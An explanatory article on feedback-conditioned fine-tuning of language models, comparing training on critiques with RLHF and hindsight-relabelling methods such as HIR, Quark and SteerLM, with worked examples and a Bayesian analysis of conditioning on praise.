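# Feedback-conditioned fine-tuning: training language models on outputs paired with their critiques

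## The basic ideas of training on critiques

Feedback-conditioned fine-tuning trains a language model on its own outputs together with the feedback they received. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already writes fluent text. A critique is feedback in ordinary language on one output, such as "correct but too long". The training data include both good and bad outputs, each paired with its critique, and the model learns to write outputs that fit a given critique. After training, the user puts praise before a request, and the model writes the kind of output that received such praise during training.

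Feedback-conditioned fine-tuning is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reduces each judgement to a number. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on good and bad answers paired with stock phrases such as "a good summary". In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used free-text critiques instead.

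One small example will serve throughout, adapted from a request that Luo and colleagues use as an illustration. A user wants a Python function, `flatten(lst)`, that takes a list of integers, some of them perhaps inside further lists, and returns all the integers in one flat list. The model writes a poor answer:

```python
def flatten(lst):
    out = []
    for item in lst:
        out += item
    return out
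```

The critique of it reads: "Removes only one layer of nesting, and crashes if the list contains a plain integer." The model also writes a good answer:

```python
def flatten(lst):
    out = []
    for item in lst:
        if isinstance(item, list):
            out += flatten(item)
        else:
            out.append(item)
    return out
```

Here the critique reads: "Correct for nested lists, and easy to read."

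### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

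$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The two `flatten` answers are identical for three lines. The fourth line starts with `out` in the poor answer and `if` in the good one. Suppose the model gives `out` a probability of 0.8 at that point and `if` a probability of 0.2. Then it will usually write the poor answer, although it can write the good one.

Supervised fine-tuning changes such probabilities by example. The trainer gives the model a text and computes the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss for `if` is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2, and would be 0.69 at 0.5 and zero at 1. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower the loss. Fine-tuning on the good answer makes `if` more probable at the fork. Fine-tuning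 on the poor answer would make `out` even more probable, so trainers leave bad outputs out of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Not every token has to count. A trainer can mask some of them, which means leaving them out of the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one. The model still reads the masked tokens, and they still affect its predictions of whatever comes later, but it gets no training in producing them. Trainers commonly mask the user's request, since the model's job is to answer requests and not to write them. Liu and colleagues mask the feedback as well, on the grounds that training the model to produce it interferes with the model's writing at test time.

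Masking is most of what feedback-conditioned fine-tuning needs. The complaint about nesting goes at the top of the text and is masked, and the model trains on the poor answer below it. The model then learns that `out` is likely *after that complaint*. When praise goes at the top of the good answer, the model learns that `if` is likely after praise. This makes the bad output usable for training, provided the model distinguishes the two cases.

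### Turning judgements into numbers

RLHF gets its signal by another route. People compare or rate outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any output a single score, a scalar reward. The language model then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes well-scored answers more probable. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), writes the core of the update as

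$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to token $a$ after text $s$, and $\Psi$ measures how good the result was. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient term. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by $\Psi$, so a positive $\Psi$ makes the token more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The judges' opinions of the answer affect training only through $\Psi$.

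Two algorithms for setting that multiplier are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and scores the token by how far the outcome was above or below the prediction. It also limits the size of each step by stopping a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough from its old value in the wanted direction.

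Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's value function and instead samples several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives that answer's score, and GRPO keeps PPO's limit on step size.

Unchecked, this kind of training can push a model into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert gives the formula in *Definitions & Background*:

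$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If training changes the probabilities at the fork in the `flatten` answers from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.22. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.19, so the divergence is not a true distance, although it is sometimes called "KL distance". RLHF compares the model being trained with the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training began. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty on this divergence to control drift, though many versions for training on reasoning problems switch it off. In feedback-conditioned fine-tuning, the reference model is also the model that generated the outputs.

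Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler way to use scores. The model writes several answers per prompt, a reward model or a correctness check scores them, and the trainer runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best ones. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt leaves five of the twenty, with scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Keeping the best five overall instead leaves two answers to one prompt and none to the prompt whose best answer scored only 0.6. Either way, the trainer discards fifteen answers, along with anything a critic might have pointed out about why they failed.

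A scalar reward loses information even about the answers that are kept. In an example from Luo and colleagues, one critique calls an answer correct but repetitive, another calls an answer brief but full of typos, and both critiques may be reduced to a reward of 0.8. If a GRPO group contains those two answers and two others that scored 0.2, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3, and both of the better answers get an advantage of exactly +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in both answers with equal weight, including the redundant lines in one and the typos in the other.

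Some feedback has no obvious numerical score. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I'm not sure, maybe try again?". They also point out that scores are not comparable across tasks, since praise is common on easy mathematics problems and rare on hard programming ones. A model that trains on both at once gets an imbalanced signal.

Scalar training can still correct specific faults. If typos lower the score on average, they will become rarer over enough samples, even if no feedback mentions them. But this can take many samples. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the common case in which the reward is a single bit, right or wrong. When a model succeeds on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attempts, reliably estimating even one component of the update can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts,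 or about a thousand for a model that is right once in a thousand tries. Written critiques could explain what went wrong in each of the 999 failures.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) orders training methods by how much of the critique they keep. Feedback-conditioned methods keep the whole text. Methods that filter outputs use the judgement only to decide which outputs stay in the data, and methods that score each reasoning step keep one number per step. Preference training, which includes RLHF, keeps the least, with one number for each comparison between two answers. This order does not reflect how well the methods perform, and a signal with more information may also be harder for a model to use.

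### Where the critique goes

A critique can improve an output without any training. Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. The error messages improve that patch but don't change the model, so it is no better at the next task. A critique changes the model only if it is included in a training sequence, and there are three places to put it.

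| Place of the critique | Training sequence in the `flatten` example | Tokens that count in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output | complaint, request, poor answer; and, as a separate sequence, praise, request, good answer | the answer |
| Between a first answer and its revision | request, poor answer, complaint, good answer | the good answer |
| After the output | request, poor answer, complaint; and, as a separate sequence, request, good answer, praise | the critique |

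In feedback-conditioned fine-tuning proper, the critique comes before the output and acts as a condition that the answer has to match. Luo and colleagues put the critique ahead of the request, between two special markers, and train the model to predict only the answer. This reverses the order of events, because the critic wrote the critique after reading the answer. At test time, the user can therefore steer the model by first choosing the praise that the answer should match, called the target feedback. In theory, the resulting model produces the reference model's outputs, reweighted by how likely each one is to draw that praise. Chain of Hindsight, a variant by Liu and colleagues, puts a bad and a good answer in one sequence, each with its own label.

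A critique placed between two answers works as advice. The model is given the request, its own failed attempt and the critique, and learns to write the revision. When the critique is "removes only one layer of nesting", `if` is much easier to predict at the fork than it was from the request alone. Researchers have disagreed about whether to keep the critique in the training data. Tayal and colleagues note that early work dropped it once the revision existed and trained on only the request and the revision, while later work kept it so that the model would learn how a given critique leads to a given correction. In Song and colleagues' version of self-distillation, the model writes revisions with the critique in its context and is then trained to produce them without it.

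When the critique comes after the output, the model is trained to predict the critique and so learns to write critiques itself. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o critique flawed solutions to mathematics problems and trained smaller models to reproduce the critiques. Across six mathematics benchmarks, these models scored 4 to 10 percent higher than models trained to imitate correct solutions. This is surprising because the benchmarks test problem solving, which the models had not been trained to do directly. The result seems to depend on how detailed the critiques are. When Luo and colleagues used the same method with brief, general comments from a lightweight model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0 percent before training to 9.1 percent. This may be entirely because a detailed critique of a wrong proof contains a good deal of mathematics,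 while a comment such as "unclear and incomplete" contains none, but the experiment does not isolate this factor.

Song and colleagues also train the model to predict the critique, but they do so in addition to reinforcement learning. The reward still trains the answers, and predicting the critiques adds a training signal for every token of feedback, on both failed and successful attempts.

Luo and colleagues compare two of these layouts with supervised fine-tuning by writing down what each method makes more probable. For a request $x$, an output $o$ and a critique $c$, supervised fine-tuning raises $\log \pi(o \mid x)$, predicting the critique raises $\log \pi(c \mid x, o)$, and conditioning on the critique raises $\log \pi(o \mid x, c)$. Robotics has the same distinction between the last two. A robot can learn to predict the result of an action, or it can learn to infer which action led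 to a result it observes. Conditioning on critiques is the second kind of learning, with the output as the action and the critique as the result.

In ordinary use, though, there is usually no $c$. A person types a request for `flatten` and wants working code on the first try. A model trained with critiques as conditions gets only the request, unless someone puts praise in front of it. A model trained on revisions has no failed attempt to improve, and one trained to write critiques has to write the code instead of reviewing it. We therefore need to find out both what a model learns from each layout and what it does without a critique.

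## Relabelling outputs in hindsight

Hindsight relabelling, an idea from robotics, replaces the goal of an attempt with one that the attempt did meet, so that a failure becomes a valid training example. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The same movement would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that other spot.

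### Robots that learn from missed targets

In one task, a simulated robot arm has to hit a puck so that it slides along a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. The arm gets a reward of −1 at every step until the puck is at the target. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so all its attempts score the same and the scores don't show which actions to reinforce.

In Hindsight Experience Replay, the policy (the network that chooses the arm's movements) takes the goal as an input. After each attempt, the software stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with the puck's stopping point as the goal, and recalculates the reward for the second copy. If the target was 60 cm away and the puck stopped at 45 cm, the records hold a failure to reach 60 cm and a success at reaching 45 cm. The second copy is valid because the goal affects how the arm moves but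 not how far a puck slides after a given hit. By training on many such distances, the network can learn how to hit the puck 60 cm.

With relabelling, the arm learned this task and two others, pushing a box and lifting one, almost perfectly, but it learned none of them without relabelling. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in five of five after retraining with small random errors in the observations. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines the method with a different kind of learning system.

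Hindsight Experience Replay still needs reinforcement learning to turn the relabelled records into a policy. Upside-down reinforcement learning needs only supervised learning. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made the reward an input. The agent receives a command such as "earn a total of 2 in the next step" and learns which action went with that outcome in its records. With few states and actions, the policy is just a proportion:

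$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded stretches that began in state $s$, lasted $d^h$ steps and earned a total reward of $d^r$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that began with action $a$. In the toy example, one action earns 2 immediately and another earns 1. The first action leads to a further step with a reward of −1, so it is the right response both to "earn 2 in one step" and to "earn 1 in two steps". The two-step run is therefore as good a training example as any other, even though its total reward is lower. In larger environments, most commands never occur exactly in the records, so a neural network learns to estimate the proportion $N^a/N$, using cross-entropy loss when the actions are discrete.

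To reach high rewards, Srivastava and colleagues repeat the process. They keep the best episodes so far, command the agent to reach a return at or somewhat above the average of the top ones, and train it on the resulting episodes. As a result, the final agent may not follow commands for low returns, which appeared only early in training. The method can also diverge where outcomes depend on chance, according to *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022).

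*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the architecture that language models use. Each step of a training sequence lists the reward still to come, the state and the action, in that order, and the model learns to predict the action. At test time, the operator sets the desired total reward at the start, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives. In feedback-conditioned fine-tuning, the critique replaces this total.

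Chen and colleagues also tested whether the bad examples help, by comparing the Decision Transformer with a model that imitates only the best 10 percent of the data, the robotics version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, the two scored about the same on average, 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for imitation. On Atari games with little data, the Decision Transformer scored much higher, 267.5 to 28.5 on Breakout and 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. But a model that imitated all the Atari data, with no reward in its input, scored 138.9 on Breakout and 85.2 on Pong. Much of the gap therefore comes from training on ten times as much data, although conditioning on reward adds a good deal on Breakout.

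The Decision Transformer's returns closely tracked the requested ones, but it is less good at combining attempts. If one recorded attempt starts well and another ends well, but none does both, no example in the data matches a request for a high total return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem trajectory stitching, describes it as the method's central limitation, and covers later variants that address it, including QDT and Elastic DT.

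### Rewriting the instruction

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied hindsight relabelling to language models. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), treats the instruction as the goal, the language model as the policy and each token as an action. Here is how HIR would handle a wrong answer to "What is 17 + 25?"

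In the sampling step, the model reads the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", followed by the question. The software samples at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model assigns it rather than favouring the most likely tokens, so the answers vary. Suppose the model writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2. 1 + 2 = 3. The answer is 32." This answer leaves out the carried 1.

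**Feedback.** A script compares the final answer with the answer key. It returns 1 if the output fits the instruction and 0 if it does not:

$$R(p, q, o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is right and } p \text{ asks for a correct answer} \\ 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is wrong and } p \text{ asks for a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the instruction, $q$ the question and $o$ the output. The answer 32 gets 0.

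The script replaces the instruction with its opposite, here "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", if the result is 0, and leaves it unchanged if the result is 1. The output now matches the instruction, and the model trains on the pair with the ordinary supervised loss. If the answer had been 42, the script would have kept the original instruction.

The software also cuts outputs at random points, moves the text before the cut into the input and trains the model on the rest. If the cut comes after "write 2.", the model learns to continue with "1 + 2 = 3. The answer is 32." Zhang and colleagues intend this to give denser feedback, since each part of an output could have its own label. In their experiments, however, the script checks only the final answer, so every part of this output gets the wrong-answer instruction. Training on the uncut output therefore teaches the model to write the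 true statement "7 + 5 = 12" when the user wants a wrong answer.

**Contrastive loss.** Training on 32 can make that answer more likely under both instructions, because the same weights serve both. A second loss term pushes the two apart. For a batch of examples it compares the probability of each output under its own instruction and question with its probability under all the others in the batch:

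$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{P(o_i \mid p_i, q_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid p_k, q_k)}$$

Suppose a batch holds just two examples, the output 32 paired with the wrong-answer instruction and the output 42 paired with the correct-answer one. If the model gives 32 a probability of 0.3 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, the loss term for 32 is 0.51. If the second probability falls to 0.02, the term drops to 0.06. In a real batch, most of the other examples contain different questions, so the model can lower this loss partly by attending to the question and ignoring the instruction.

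**Entropy term.** A last term, with a weight of only 0.001, rewards the model for spreading its probability over many outputs. Without it the model might settle on a few answers too early, and the next round of sampling would find nothing new. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta L_{\text{entropy}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. The updated model then samples again. Such repeated cycles of generating, judging and training are online rounds.

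The relabelled arithmetic answer is a less useful training example than the relabelled puck. A puck that stops at 45 cm shows how to reach a specific goal close to the original 60 cm. The instruction "Generate a wrong answer" fits 32, 43 and 1,000 equally well, and learning to produce wrong answers does not obviously help a model produce right ones.

### The BigBench test

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 tasks from BigBench, a collection of difficult tests for language models. They used FLAN-T5-large, a 2022 model with under a billion parameters, and trained on 80 percent of each task's questions and tested on the rest. PPO's reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Final-Answer RL is, despite its name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the right answers. They also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the answer key for reference. The averages below, in percent, come from their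 task-by-task results.

| Training | All 12 tasks | Tracking 5 objects | Tracking 7 objects | Geometric shapes | Other 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 32.2 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 42.6 |
| Final-Answer RL | 56.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 64.6 |
| HIR | 67.7 | 61.2 | 42.6 | 90.3 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the answer key | 64.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 90.0 | 72.1 |

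HIR beat PPO by 33.0 points and Final-Answer RL by 11.5. (The paper's introduction attributes similar margins to the wrong methods.) The comparison with Final-Answer RL matters more here because the two methods differ mainly in whether wrong answers stay in the data. About three quarters of the 11.5-point margin comes from three tasks, and the average advantage on the other nine is 4 points.

The wrong answers probably don't explain the two large gains on tracking objects either. These are multiple-choice questions about who holds which ball after a series of swaps, and guessing would get 20 percent with five options and 14 percent with seven. Fine-tuning on the answer key did no better than guessing, although it had more information than HIR, including the right answer to every training question. Something else in the training must have made the difference. The scores also look unstable.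 With HIR, the smaller FLAN-T5-base scored 68.3 on seven objects and only 36.8 on the easier version with five.

HIR was also sensitive to its settings. On a deduction task with three objects, it scored 91.7, but only 48.3 without the entropy term. Without label smoothing, which stops the model from becoming too certain of its training tokens, it scored 23.3, below the untrained model's 33.3. PPO may have been poorly tuned. Zhang and colleagues searched 16 combinations of settings on a single task and used the best one for all twelve tasks, and PPO hardly changed the model's performance on several of them. The experiment showed that relabelling could work on a language model, but it is weak evidence that relabelling beats well-tuned alternatives.

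### Grades as conditions

A correct-or-wrong label suits arithmetic. For qualities that come in degrees, such as politeness, researchers used grades.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, turned reward scores into special tokens. Their method has the model write continuations of many prompts, scores them with a reward function and sorts them into equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own token. The model then trains to produce each text after its prompt and token, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model $p_0$:

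$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $r_k$ the token for quantile $k$. In the next round the model writes under the token for the best quantile, the software adds the new texts to the pool and sorts it again, and training continues. Users put the same token before their prompts at test time.

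Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid offensive text, using Quark with five quantiles and a reward from a commercial toxicity classifier. Before training, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic was 52.0 percent. PPO reduced it to 4.4 percent and Quark to 3.5 percent, and Quark's text was slightly more fluent than PPO's. However, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score. When human raters compared the two methods' outputs on these prompts, they judged each less toxic equally often.

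Lu and colleagues also tried training on the best quantile alone. Toxicity fell further, from 3.5 to 1.4 percent, but the text became much less fluent and the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. The lower quantiles therefore kept the model's language varied but did not make it less toxic. Generating under random tokens instead of the best token raised the average of the worst toxicity scores from 0.19 to 0.29.

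A Quark token indicates only an output's rank within the current pool. As the pool improves, the text in every quantile improves too, so the token for the worst quantile ends up marking better text than it did at the start.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used several scores at once. They first trained a model to predict scores from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, written as text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They used this predictor to label large sets of existing conversations, then trained a second model to write each answer given the prompt and the scores. The second model then answered prompts with the quality score set to 9, the predictor scored the answers, and the second model was trained on them with these new scores. This is hindsight relabelling, since an answer requested at quality 9 but scored 5 enters the data as a 5.

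On 80 test prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, the largest SteerLM model scored 104.2 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's total. A LLaMA model trained with RLHF scored 94.2 percent, but Guanaco, which had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, scored 102.4 percent. These systems were built on different base models, so the scores are weak evidence about the labels' effect.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, has a better comparison. It trained Llama 3 70B on Open Assistant, where the answers vary widely in quality, and on Daring Anteater, where they are mostly good, each with and without scores as a condition.

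| Training data | Scores as condition | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | no | 6.75 | 0.514 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Open Assistant | yes | 7.44 | 0.571 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Daring Anteater | no | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Daring Anteater | yes | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |

The scores improved the model on all four benchmarks when the training data was of mixed quality, and roughly doubled its result on Arena Hard. With good data, they helped only on MT Bench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose which version of a model to keep. We would expect this pattern if the scores work by separating good answers from bad ones, because good data contains few bad answers.

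### What a coarse label leaves out

Coarse labels are practical because each one appears in thousands of examples, which gives the model plenty of evidence about what it means, and because the user knows exactly which label to put before a request. Finer grades can carry more information. Lu and colleagues found that using more quantiles lowered toxicity but slightly reduced fluency. Scoring attributes such as verbosity and correctness separately can also distinguish answers that would get the same overall score.

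None of these labels shows where an output went wrong or why. In the `flatten` example, HIR would mark the poor answer as wrong, Quark would put it in a low quantile and SteerLM would give it a low quality score. A function with a misspelt variable name could get the same labels. The model has to learn from many examples that the problem is how the function handles nested lists, whereas the critique identifies this in one sentence.

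The numbers can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues had to lower their default request for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. Answers in their new dataset were about three times as long as in the old one, and a 4 now produced worse text. Human raters also disagree about some attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement after extensive filtering was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity.

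Finally, the trainer has to choose the labels in advance. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that anyone who later wants to steer the model along a new dimension has to start the training again. They extend an earlier method of pretraining with good and bad tokens, replacing a few hand-picked labels with a vocabulary of 844 features extracted from another model's internal activity.

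The original versions of HIR, Quark and SteerLM are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues replaced SteerLM with SteerLM 2.0 because the original did nothing to enforce the requested scores. The new version samples ten answers per prompt and uses the reward model to work out how likely each should be under those scores. It raised the MT Bench score to 8.28, the best of the methods they compared, but stayed below ordinary fine-tuning on the other three benchmarks. Other researchers replaced the labels with language, as in Chain of Hindsight. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) then conditioned on written feedback, and Luo and colleagues later used free-text critiques.

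## What a model generates when asked for praised output

Luo and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive what a model would write after praise if it had learned perfectly, from unlimited data, which outputs go with which critiques. Most of the strengths and limits of conditioning on praise follow from this result.

### Reweighting the reference model

Each training example arises in two steps. The reference model writes an output $o$ for a request $x$ with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$, and the critic then writes a critique $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x, o)$. The probability of the pair is the product of the two. To predict the output from the request and the critique, the model has to learn how common that output is among the examples with that critique:

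$$p(o \mid x, c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} p_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o')}$$

The denominator is the overall probability that an answer to this request receives this critique. It is the same for every output, so a perfectly trained model generates each output with probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, o)$.

The model can't apply this formula directly during generation, because the critic evaluates only finished answers. Instead, it learns the same reweighting token by token. At the fork in the `flatten` example, the reference model gives `out` a probability of 0.8 and `if` a probability of 0.2. Suppose that 5 percent of the functions that continue with `out` draw praise, compared with 80 percent of those that continue with `if`. Multiplying each token's probability by its praise rate gives 0.04 for `out` and 0.16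 for `if`. Dividing both by their sum shows that, when asked for praised output, the model should give `out` a probability of 0.2 and `if` a probability of 0.8.

The formula has a separate denominator for each request. If a critic praises one kind of task far less often than another, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the result doesn't change. In theory, scores therefore don't need to be comparable across tasks, although tasks that receive little praise still give the model fewer praised examples to learn from.

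The wording of the praise also matters, since $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the critic writes those exact words. Asking for "correct and easy to read" favours readable functions over faster ones that the critic usually calls "correct and fast".

### How much praise one round gains

Suppose the reference model answers a request with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these answers receive a particular praise comment with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In a batch of 1,000 answers, we would expect 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs, of which 60, 150 and 90 receive the praise. A, B and C therefore make up 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 of the 300 praised answers, and the model learns to generate them with these probabilities after the praise.

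The expected chance of praise rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The probability of C, the best answer, triples, but the model still writes B more often than C and writes A one time in five. Conditioning on praise produces a typical praised answer, which may be much worse than the best one.

The size of the gain follows from the same arithmetic. Write $q_i$ for the reference probability of answer $i$, $s_i$ for its chance of praise and $\bar{s} = \sum_i q_i s_i$ for the average chance. After conditioning, answer $i$ has probability $q_i s_i / \bar{s}$, so the new average is $\sum_i q_i s_i^2 / \bar{s}$. Subtracting the old average gives

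$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sum_i q_i s_i^2 - \bar{s}^2}{\bar{s}} = \frac{\text{variance of } s}{\text{mean of } s}$$

In the example, the variance is 0.072 and the mean is 0.30, which gives the gain of 0.24. The gain is never negative, and it is zero when every answer the model writes has the same chance of praise, however high or low.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves a more general version for sequences of decisions. In one example, the original policy chooses two actions equally often, and they succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50 percent to only 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible improvement. Russo shows that the relative gain equals the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the distance between the old and new policies. In the three-answer example both are 0.8. A trainer can therefore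 estimate the improvement by comparing the two models' probabilities, without collecting new critiques.

These results assume exact conditioning and measure success by the critic's praise. If the critic makes mistakes, true quality still rises as long as it is positively correlated with the chance of praise. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a similar condition for models that retrain on selected outputs.

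### The link to reinforcement learning

The reweighted distribution is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. Let $c^+$ be the target feedback, and let the reward for an output be the logarithm of its chance of drawing $c^+$. The problem is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x, o)\big] - D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

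In the example, the rewards for A, B and C are −2.30, −0.69 and −0.11. The reference model itself has no penalty and an average reward of −1.60. A model that always writes C has a reward of −0.11 but a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −2.41. The reweighted probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 score −1.20, which is the maximum. We can see why by rearranging the objective:

$$\log p(c^+ \mid x) - D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, c^+)\big)$$

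The first term is the log of the overall chance of praise, here log 0.30, and doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero only when $\pi$ equals the reweighted distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) made this connection for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that also covers agents.

Reinforcement learning would need the value of $\log p(c^+ \mid x, o)$ for each answer. A human critic can't supply this. People can write a critique, but they can't give the probability that they would have written a particular sentence. Ordinary supervised training needs only the critiques themselves. For a given request and critique, the average cross-entropy loss is

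$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[-\log \pi(o \mid x, c)\big] = H + D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reweighted distribution and does not depend on the model being trained. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model closer to that distribution. The same training works for praise, complaints and mixed critiques, so the trainer doesn't have to sort them.

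Supervised training minimises the forward KL divergence, which takes the target distribution as its first argument, and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, which takes it as its second. Both have the same minimum if the model can match the target exactly. If it can't, forward KL is large when the model gives very low probability to answers that drew praise, so the model tends to spread its probability over all of them, and over some poor answers in between. Reverse KL is large when the model often writes answers that rarely draw praise, so training tends to concentrate probability on a few answers that reliably do. We therefore expect a feedback-conditioned model to produce more varied outputs, and a few more poor ones, than a model trained by reinforcement learning.

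### Repeating the step

Suppose that the model answers under the same target feedback in every online round, and that each round trains it perfectly. The distribution from the last round then takes the place of the reference model in the formula, which multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of praise once more:

$$p_k(o \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o)^k$$

| | A | B | C | Expected chance of praise |
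|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After 1 round | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that such a process converges to the best choice available to the initial model. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the three-answer example, their bound guarantees an expected chance of praise within 0.01 of C's 0.9 after 12 rounds, though 9 are enough. The guarantee weakens when the second-best answer is nearly as good as the best.

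The formula for $p_k$ is also the solution to the reinforcement learning problem above with the KL penalty multiplied by $1/k$. Ten ideal rounds are therefore equivalent to training with a tenth of the penalty. Although each round moves the model only a little, repeated rounds let it drift further from its starting point and make its outputs less varied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for models retrained only on selected outputs, where the expected reward rises and its variance shrinks to zero.

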